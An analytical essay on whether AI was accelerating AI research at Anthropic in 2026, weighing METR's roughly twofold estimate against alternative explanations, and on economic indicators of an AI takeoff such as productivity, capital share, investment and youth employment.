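*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists the two conditions of Anthropic's rule under the policy in force since July 2026. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or another input.

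OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets a much higher threshold. A model must produce a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain this for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and a step of that size would have to take about four weeks. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 applies once companies have used AI to make progress "substantially" faster than the historical rate, but gives no fixed multiple.

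Expected progress can trigger Anthropic's rule, so the rule can raise an alarm before a change appears in any data. But its false-alarm rate is unknown, because the alarm depends on the company's own forecast, and the company may change its plans before anyone can compare that forecast with the outcome.

### A common rule, tried on Claude Mythos

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot easily compare such rules or check whether a company has crossed one. It proposes a common minimum that an auditor could verify, though any company could still adopt a stricter rule. The minimum would be based on expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but on the speed of progress for automated AI research, because that research could worsen many different risks.

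The method has three steps: choose a measure of progress, estimate its normal trend, and test whether a new model breaks that trend. The alarm goes off if progress runs at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Unlike the companies' rules, the alarm does not depend on whether AI was the cause.

| Rule | Speed-up required | Evidence | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
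| Anthropic | 2 times | Observed or expected | Plausibly |
| OpenAI | 5 times, for several months | Observed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantial" | Observed | Yes |
| Anterola and colleagues | 5 times, for at least 3 months | Observed | No |

Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Its estimated score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 161, up from 145 for an earlier model 134 days before. At an annual rate, that is

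(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points.

The normal trend is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66 and the alarm does not fire. If that ratio had lasted, it would have met the numerical part of Anthropic's rule.

The calculation uses only two scores, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 95 per cent range for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. That range rules out a fivefold acceleration but does not show whether progress had doubled in speed.

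A fivefold threshold makes false alarms from this kind of noise very unlikely. Over three months, the same errors give the ratio a standard error of about 0.7. If nothing had changed, a twofold threshold would give a false alarm in about 7 per cent of three-month windows, or once every three and a half years. A fivefold threshold would give one only if the ratio were too high by almost six standard errors. A twofold threshold could be similarly reliable if it measured progress over a full year, but it would then take much longer to confirm a real acceleration.

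The drawback of the fivefold rule is that it can detect an acceleration only after a great deal of progress. At five times the normal rate, three months bring 20.5 points, as much as the old trend would deliver in 15 months. That is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A lasting doubling or tripling of speed would never trigger the rule.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose the rate of progress doubled every year, from 16.4 points a year to 33, 66 and then 131. A fivefold rule that compared each year with the one before would never fire, because each increase would be only twofold. Compared with the original 16.4 points, the third year of acceleration would be eight times as fast.

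Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends on which years it covers. The trend of 16.4 points a year is close to the slope that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found after the 2024 break. The slope before the break converts to about 8.4 points a year. If that slope were the baseline, the ratio for Mythos would be 5.2 and the alarm would fire.

### "Too early to tell"

The first public argument over Anthropic's speed in 2026 was about full automation rather than acceleration. In its February risk report, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no".

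METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders could not use that monitoring to check the company's conclusion.

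Mythos then made the question of acceleration urgent, because it represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Benjamin Todd wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the public ECI, and Todd's best guess was that the AECI gave more weight to coding and tasks for AI agents.

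Todd considered several explanations for the high score. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after lagging on the index. The company could have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which it could not repeat at the same pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. AI systems might also have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

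Todd thought the most plausible explanations for six months of progress in two months were a fluke or catching up, and an unusually large training run. This was partly because AI's effect on productivity seemed too small to explain a threefold speed-up. Todd doubted the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times.

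Anthropic also said at the time that the gains it could identify came from human research, and that earlier AI models had given no significant help. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend. Todd suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two major models were above trend on the ECI, and watching time horizons, Anthropic's revenue and the price of computing.

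### The private estimate of August

By August, Anthropic's estimate was close to its threshold. In its public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

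METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such estimate, but a sharp threshold gives a company a reason to care which side it reports.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so the public learned of the narrow margin about three months after Anthropic's report.

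### METR's assessment of November 2026

On the same day, METR published its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached it. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

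The main public evidence is the AECI. METR compared its slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
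| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval is good evidence that progress on these tests sped up, but weak evidence that its pace doubled. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale and the observer has no prior opinion, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true ratio is at least 2. The other analyses weaken even the case for acceleration, because a ratio of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no change.

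The figure of 1.4 for all developers matches the slope change in Epoch AI's public data since late 2025. METR gave two possible reasons why the 1.4 figure is lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that models were nearing the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, and that scores on well-specified tasks might not reflect wider abilities.

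METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 per cent, and thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it was beginning to. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

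If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone has not doubled it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times. Whether that meets Anthropic's threshold depends on how one reads the rule. Cotra reads it as requiring that overall progress double and that AI plausibly be the reason. On that reading, METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A stricter reader could require AI to account for the whole doubling.

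Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and share its main conclusions about risk, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for much of the reasoning.

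Bot Mutiny also lists facts that affect how far to trust that judgement. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests a particular error in the estimate, but the estimate would be easier to trust if a second evaluator had the same access.

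Shortly before METR published its report, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement therefore does not confirm METR's finding that AI had already caused most of a doubling.

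### Thirteen months to recognition

The acceleration began around October 2025 and METR published its finding in November 2026, a recognition lag of about 13 months. Anthropic had an estimate near two in a private report after about ten months. Both lags are shorter than those for past changes in productivity growth, which economists took at least four years to recognize.

The rule for a change of slope suggests that much of this lag was unavoidable. METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. The two trends diverge by about 3.4 points every three months. Suppose a new model set a record every three months and each score had an error of 3 points. An observer who knew the old trend and the date of the change would then need three models, or about nine months, to have a good chance of detecting it. Those nine months would have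 ended in July 2026. Investigating and publishing took METR most of the remaining time.

Public data would have taken longer to show the change. The case for a new slope in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) depends on models that Anthropic had not released. The public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no later change of pace. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times for a later Haiku model. Newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

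The result still surprised many forecasters. Lifland and colleagues had published a model of AI progress less than three months earlier, and even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that progress in November 2026 would be at least 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

Someone who initially gave a large speed-up a 4 per cent chance would need evidence 24 times as likely under a large speed-up as under a smaller one to reach even odds. METR's private evidence may be that strong, but readers of the public version cannot tell. Lifland and colleagues accepted METR's estimate and concluded that their model had been wrong. Mowshowitz thought the surprise reflected earlier mistakes, since the companies had been reporting a similar speed-up for months.

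### Did reasoning models reach Anthropic late?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave the most detailed alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still running in late 2026. The public index had already shown a break in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and frontier progress roughly doubled in speed. After looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist argued that this break came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's continued on their earlier trend.

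Anthropic's slope then roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public index too. Each company appears to have doubled its speed once. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. On this view, the simplest explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic about a year after it reached OpenAI.

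One difficulty with this explanation is that Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation can still be right if the company substantially increased this kind of training only later in the year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is strong evidence against the idea that the acceleration came from Anthropic building bigger models sooner. It is weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from general training to reinforcement learning without changing how fast its total compute grows.

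METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, so it could have looked for such a shift. If it found one or ruled one out, the public version of its report doesn't give the details. One Anthropic researcher in the report favoured an explanation that the company redacted, disclosing only that the explanation was not AI. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

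OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily, so if agents caused the acceleration at Anthropic, OpenAI should eventually show a second break too. GPT-6 Astra's score gives no sign of one, since it fell within the range expected from Epoch AI's existing trend. This slightly supports nostalgebraist's view. But OpenAI's internal models may be further ahead of its public ones, or its researchers may have benefited from agents later than Anthropic's did.

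### A jump, a new slope or both

The size of Mythos complicates the estimate even if the data are accurate. A larger model can produce a one-off jump in capability, and part of that jump would appear as a steeper slope if the fitted line allowed only a kink. To test this, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model refit METR's chart in several ways. When the fit included a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the fit placed the change of slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the ratio was 1.69.

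These fits make the acceleration smaller but do not remove it. They also use very few models. The chart includes two pairs of models with matching dates, and dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. Scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If the paired models do share an origin, counting them as separate evidence would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

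A fit to the smaller Opus models alone gave an even steeper slope of about 35 points a year. But Opus cannot keep gaining on Mythos at that rate for long without overtaking it. Anthropic may have used Mythos to help train the smaller models, in which case the steep slope would reflect a temporary catch-up rather than a lasting change in research speed.

### More computing power for experiments

Faster growth in the computing power used for experiments could also speed up progress, even if training compute stayed on the same path. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 per cent. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them.

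The formula in the last section for research speed, labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>, shows how this could happen. Suppose AI doubles what researchers can do and the company doubles its computing power for experiments to match. Research then runs twice as fast. The labour gain alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, or 46 per cent of the increase. The extra computing power alone would have contributed 37 per cent, and the remaining 17 per cent comes from the two rising together.

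There is no neutral way to assign that last part. One could also credit AI with the whole increase if the company would not have bought the extra computing power without AI. The distinction matters for forecasting because AI can improve without new hardware, while a chip shortage could stop the growth of experimental compute. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow progress more effectively than METR's attribution to AI might suggest.

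But the argument depends on how much computing power Anthropic actually bought, and an incentive to buy more doesn't show that the company managed to get it. Experimental compute was probably already growing before October 2025, and that growth is part of the earlier trend, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it started growing faster.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

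If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra starts from the idea that capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which make each unit of compute go further. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add together. If each contributed one unit a year, total progress was two units. To reach four units while training compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If methods had been responsible for two thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

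Finding better methods also requires experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making research two to three times as fast through labour alone requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones more quickly. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up each researcher about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

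That is much higher than Kwa's central estimate, based on code output, of 2.5 for spring 2026. By the same reasoning, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Either AI became far more useful between spring and autumn, or other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thought.

In METR's account, factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025, when AI was contributing much less, but AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026. Yet a single straight line fits the scores since October 2025 reasonably well. For progress to have held a steady pace, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the other factors faded.

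That could have happened, but it would be a coincidence. dprkay suggests a simpler history in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The public data are too sparse to distinguish between the two histories.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that Anthropic, or an evaluator with access to its records, could check.

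| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training arrived late | A sharp rise in reinforcement learning in late 2025, and no second break at OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning compute by month, and a separate trend for each company |
| Mythos was a larger model | A jump at Mythos and a smaller change of slope | Scores for models trained with equal compute |
| More compute for experiments | Faster growth in experimental compute after October 2025 | Experimental compute by month |
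| AI did more of the research | Faster progress for teams with better AI, and later breaks at other companies | Trials that give a random half of teams a stronger model |

Waiting for more benchmark scores would be slow. Late adoption of reasoning training would change the slope once and then leave a straight line, whereas compounding gains from AI should keep bending the line upwards. Telling these shapes apart takes about 2.5 times as many readings as detecting the original change. At one model every three months, that means about two years from October 2025. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, so the scores might not distinguish the two explanations before then.

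A straight line would not rule out AI as the cause either. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI's contribution has to keep rising to keep progress at its new pace. Compute records would be more informative, because they could show whether the other causes changed at the right time and by enough to matter.

Anthropic could publish its monthly reinforcement learning and experimental compute from 2025 as an index, with the first month set to 100. That would show when each input accelerated without disclosing the company's total computing power or its methods. The figures will become less useful to competitors as they age, so delaying their release could answer part of Anthropic's objection to publishing them now.

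## Signs of takeoff in output, productivity, capital and jobs

By the end of 2026, AI had changed what American companies invest in, and perhaps whom they hire, but national output showed no sign of takeoff. US productivity was growing faster than in the 2010s. Economists disagreed about how much AI had contributed, partly because the faster growth began before many firms were using it.

### Nordhaus's six tests

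If growth were heading towards 20 per cent a year, the national accounts should show signs of it beforehand. Nordhaus derived six tests from his growth model and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| What should happen | Why | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Otherwise a shortage of workers limits growth | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | Machines multiply output per worker | No |
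| Capital's share of income rises | Capital does more of the work | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Information capital accumulates quickly | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Firms switch to the input that improves fastest | Yes, slowly |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use information technology | This would reveal gains that official figures for technology miss | No |

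Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to judge how far away a singularity was. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent. The share would reach that level around 2100 if it kept rising at its recent pace of just under half a percentage point a year. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

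Nordhaus calls this kind of projection "primitive". It extends the recent trend, so it cannot allow for the acceleration that a takeoff would bring, but it provides a baseline for judging new data. Working backwards from its figure for 2100 gives a capital share of about 45 per cent in 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves about 47 per cent for capital. Capital's share is therefore only slightly above a projection made years before ChatGPT, so the record low in workers' share is weak evidence of a break.

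### Stanford's 12 series

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) turned Nordhaus's approach into a public dashboard, the Takeoff Tracker, which it launched in June and later renamed the Transformation Tracker. It kept three of his six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped two because timely figures are hard to get, and the sixth, the ratio of capital to output, because it might rise or fall. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as machines accumulated, but Stanford's researchers think it would eventually fall because each machine would produce more and more.

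They added output growth, energy use, electricity generation, real interest rates and a "network-adjusted" capital share. This is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If it reached 100 per cent, machines could make more machines without human labour. Two of the 12 series track this share, one for electronics and one for whichever industry has the highest share. These two series are a more direct test of the mechanism behind explosive growth than most of the others, and neither was rising in mid-2026.

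Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains how the researchers grade each series:

1. They convert shares to logits, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that the values have no upper or lower limit.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019. The model has autoregressive residuals, which means that a deviation from the trend in one period partly carries over to the next.
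3. They use the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories and refit it to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the trend.
4. From each refitted model, they simulate values after 2019. These vary around the trend's 2010 level, not around a continuation of the trend.
5. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated ones.

The table shows how many series received each grade. The third column gives the number expected if every series had stayed at its 2010 level apart from ordinary fluctuations and the simulations described those fluctuations correctly.

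| Evidence | Position among simulated values | Expected by chance | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 20th percentile or below | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | Between the 20th and 80th | 7.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Mild | 80th to 95th | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Strong | 95th or above | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Signs of takeoff were strong in capital's share of income and in the share of software and research in business assets. In June they were mild in three other series: information equipment as a share of all business equipment, software as a share of software and research, and electricity generation. In July they were also mild in real interest rates. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) was neutral in both months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence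 of takeoff.

### What the grades can detect

Five series show mild or strong evidence, about twice as many as expected by chance. If the series were independent, five or more would reach those grades by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and six or more about 2 per cent. But several series overlap (software, for example, is part of two), so clusters of high grades should be more common than that.

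A larger problem is that the simulations are centred on 2010. A series that rises every year by a tenth of the standard deviation of its fluctuations would be 1.6 standard deviations above its 2010 level after 16 years, which is close to the 95th percentile. It would provide "mild" evidence by about 2019 and "strong" evidence by about 2026, even though its trend had not changed.

This is probably what happened with the two strong series. Stanford's notes describe both as continuing their historical upward trends. The researchers chose the 2010 level because they count a persistent trend as evidence. That makes sense for judging whether the economy is moving towards the state Nordhaus described, because in his simulation capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off. But the 2010 level is less useful for detecting a regime change, which requires a comparison with the old trend.

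Extending the old trends would probably remove both strong grades, but it could also strengthen some of the mild ones. For example, information equipment's share of all business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered, so its recent level would look more unusual against a continued decline than against its 2010 level. Publishing both comparisons would show which grades depend on which comparison is used.

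The growth series have the opposite weakness, because they are noisy enough to hide a substantial change. If quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier examples, its one-year average has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. That average would have to be about 2.5 points above its 2010 trend to be graded "strong" evidence. After a lasting 1-point rise in growth, it would reach "strong" only about 16 per cent of the time, and at least "mild" less than half the time. A neutral grade for productivity is therefore evidence against explosive growth, but not against a moderate improvement.

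### The dispute over US productivity

In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity takeoff was finally visible. New data had lowered the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its earlier average of 1.4 per cent (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, 2026).

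The revision to jobs can explain only a small part of that 1.3-point increase. The United States has nearly 160 million payroll jobs, so removing 403,000 lowers employment by about a quarter of a per cent and raises productivity by about the same amount.

Torsten Slok, an economist quoted by Fortune (2026), saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, but said the gains might arrive later, once firms had learned to use the technology. The Decoder was also doubtful, arguing that the data were noisy and that spending on AI infrastructure could have raised output without making anyone more productive. By contrast, aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI gains in the revised data and reported that the economist Jason Furman now agreed with Brynjolfsson.

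The most detailed reply is CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Productivity growth rose from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 per cent after 2022, and the paper attributes most of the rise to firms that kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let their workforces shrink. Output grew at about its earlier pace, but annual growth in labour input fell by 1.3 percentage points. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent.

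Slower growth in hours doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the productivity rise, because AI that replaced workers could also slow hours. Comparing industries is more useful. CSIS tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted where growth in hours slowed most after 2022 or where productivity accelerated, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict where growth in hours slowed. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the early part of the rise. But the detailed productivity data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so we can infer little from them about 2025 and 2026.

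CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07 per cent over the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the timing of the recent productivity pickup. They think it reflects causes that predate generative AI, although AI will probably have large effects on productivity eventually.

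The size of the pickup in productivity growth depends on the comparison period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth at 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, and 2.2 per cent since 1947. The 0.8-point rise from the previous cycle is only about 1.1 standard errors if quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, so it could be chance.

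### A strong quarter, after revision

US productivity data released at the end of 2026 made the case for an acceleration look stronger. The first official estimate of annualised growth in the third quarter, published on 5 November, was 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised it to 4.9 per cent, the highest rate since 2020. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the revision to growth in total output, which was revised up from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent.

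This revision was larger than the increase in trend growth economists were debating. Even the higher figure would supply only about a fifth of the evidence that Page's rule needs to signal a 1-point rise from the 1.5 per cent baseline. The quarter was strong, but productivity grew by 2.4 per cent over the full year, the same as CSIS's average for the period since 2022, so there was no sign yet of a further acceleration.

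The next few years should be more informative. If the rise came from firms shedding surplus workers, it should fade once they have none left, so that explanation becomes less plausible the longer fast growth continues. Business output rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter with no increase in hours. Several more quarters like that would look much more like the 1990s than a staffing adjustment.

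### The investment boom

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far has been on spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of US output. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share of the economy than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

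Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much spending on data centres and their equipment had raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of output. He assumed that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to domestic output. That leaves about 0.3 per cent of output, and the full simulation gave the same figure. Including the effect of the boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to 0.6 per cent.

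The boom can therefore explain only a small part of the rise in productivity growth. Furman's simulation starts in mid-2024, so an effect of 0.6 per cent adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth. The boom's effect on productivity is even smaller, because the extra demand also creates jobs. The rise that CSIS describes was about 1.1 percentage points a year and began before the boom.

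The simulation leaves out any gains from using AI. By November, Furman saw possible signs of such gains but called them "debatable and not large", a considerably more cautious view than the one attributed to him in March.

High investment shows that companies expect AI to pay off, not that it already has. But it can still raise several series in Stanford's dashboard, including electricity generation and information equipment's share of business equipment, so those series could reach "strong" during a building boom that later failed. The boom was also narrow, with private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment falling from 16.8 per cent of output in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

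### Comparing industries by their exposure to AI

In a July 2026 Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen propose a way to separate investment from its results. They divide public data into three groups, in the order they expect effects to appear.

| Group | Examples | Reading in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | METR's time horizons, chip costs, Korean memory-chip prices | Capabilities advancing rapidly |
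| Investment and adoption | Spending by large technology firms, data-centre construction, a census survey of AI use | Investment booming, adoption rising but often shallow |
| Productivity and labour | Productivity by industry, youth unemployment, layoffs and vacancies | Limited effects, concentrated in a few areas |

They concluded that the economy was in a buildout phase and had not yet entered a period of widespread job displacement.

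The most useful part for attribution is a comparison of productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. The high group includes information, finance and professional services, and the low group includes construction, utilities and transport. Productivity grew faster in the high group, but it had done so before generative AI as well, so the gap itself is not evidence of an AI effect. Soto and colleagues looked for a widening gap and did not find one.

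Comparing productivity growth in highly exposed industries with growth in other industries could work better than tracking the national figure. Suppose the highly exposed industries produce a third of output and AI raises their productivity growth by 3 points. National productivity growth rises by only 1 point, but the gap between the two groups widens by 3. Even if the gap were twice as noisy as the national figure, each quarter of data would provide more than twice as much evidence of a change. A recession or a change in statistical methods that affected all industries equally would also leave the gap unchanged.

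The comparison becomes less useful as AI spreads. If construction firms start using AI for planning, the low-exposure group will benefit too, and the gap between the groups will understate AI's effect. Highly exposed industries may also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In finance and other services, statisticians often infer output from revenue, so falling prices can distort measured productivity.

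Soto and colleagues suggest that other signs of a broader shift would be a lasting change in employment among exposed groups, or a link between AI investment and productivity gains. They don't say how large any of these changes would have to be, so their note identifies what to watch but doesn't provide a test with a known error rate.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP and found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends the analysis to April 2026 with a fixed sample of 25,000 firms. These firms had 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT came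 out.

| Employment growth per year since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |

Over the whole period, employment of young workers fell by about 12 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 7 per cent in the least exposed. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, with no clear pattern in those where people mainly work alongside it. This supports an AI explanation, since a general slowdown in hiring would not obviously affect these two groups of occupations differently.

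Other researchers question whether AI caused the decline. Lambert and Schindler found a similar decline in junior hiring but could explain it by exposure to remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that their pattern remains after they control for remote work and interest rates. Tucker found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

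The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the national household survey. That need not contradict the payroll results, because the affected group is so small that a national survey could easily miss the effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the payroll sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38 per cent. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed jobs were under 3 per cent of the sample. Their employment grew 5.8 percentage points a year more slowly than that of young workers in the least exposed jobs, or about 0.16 per cent of all employment a year.

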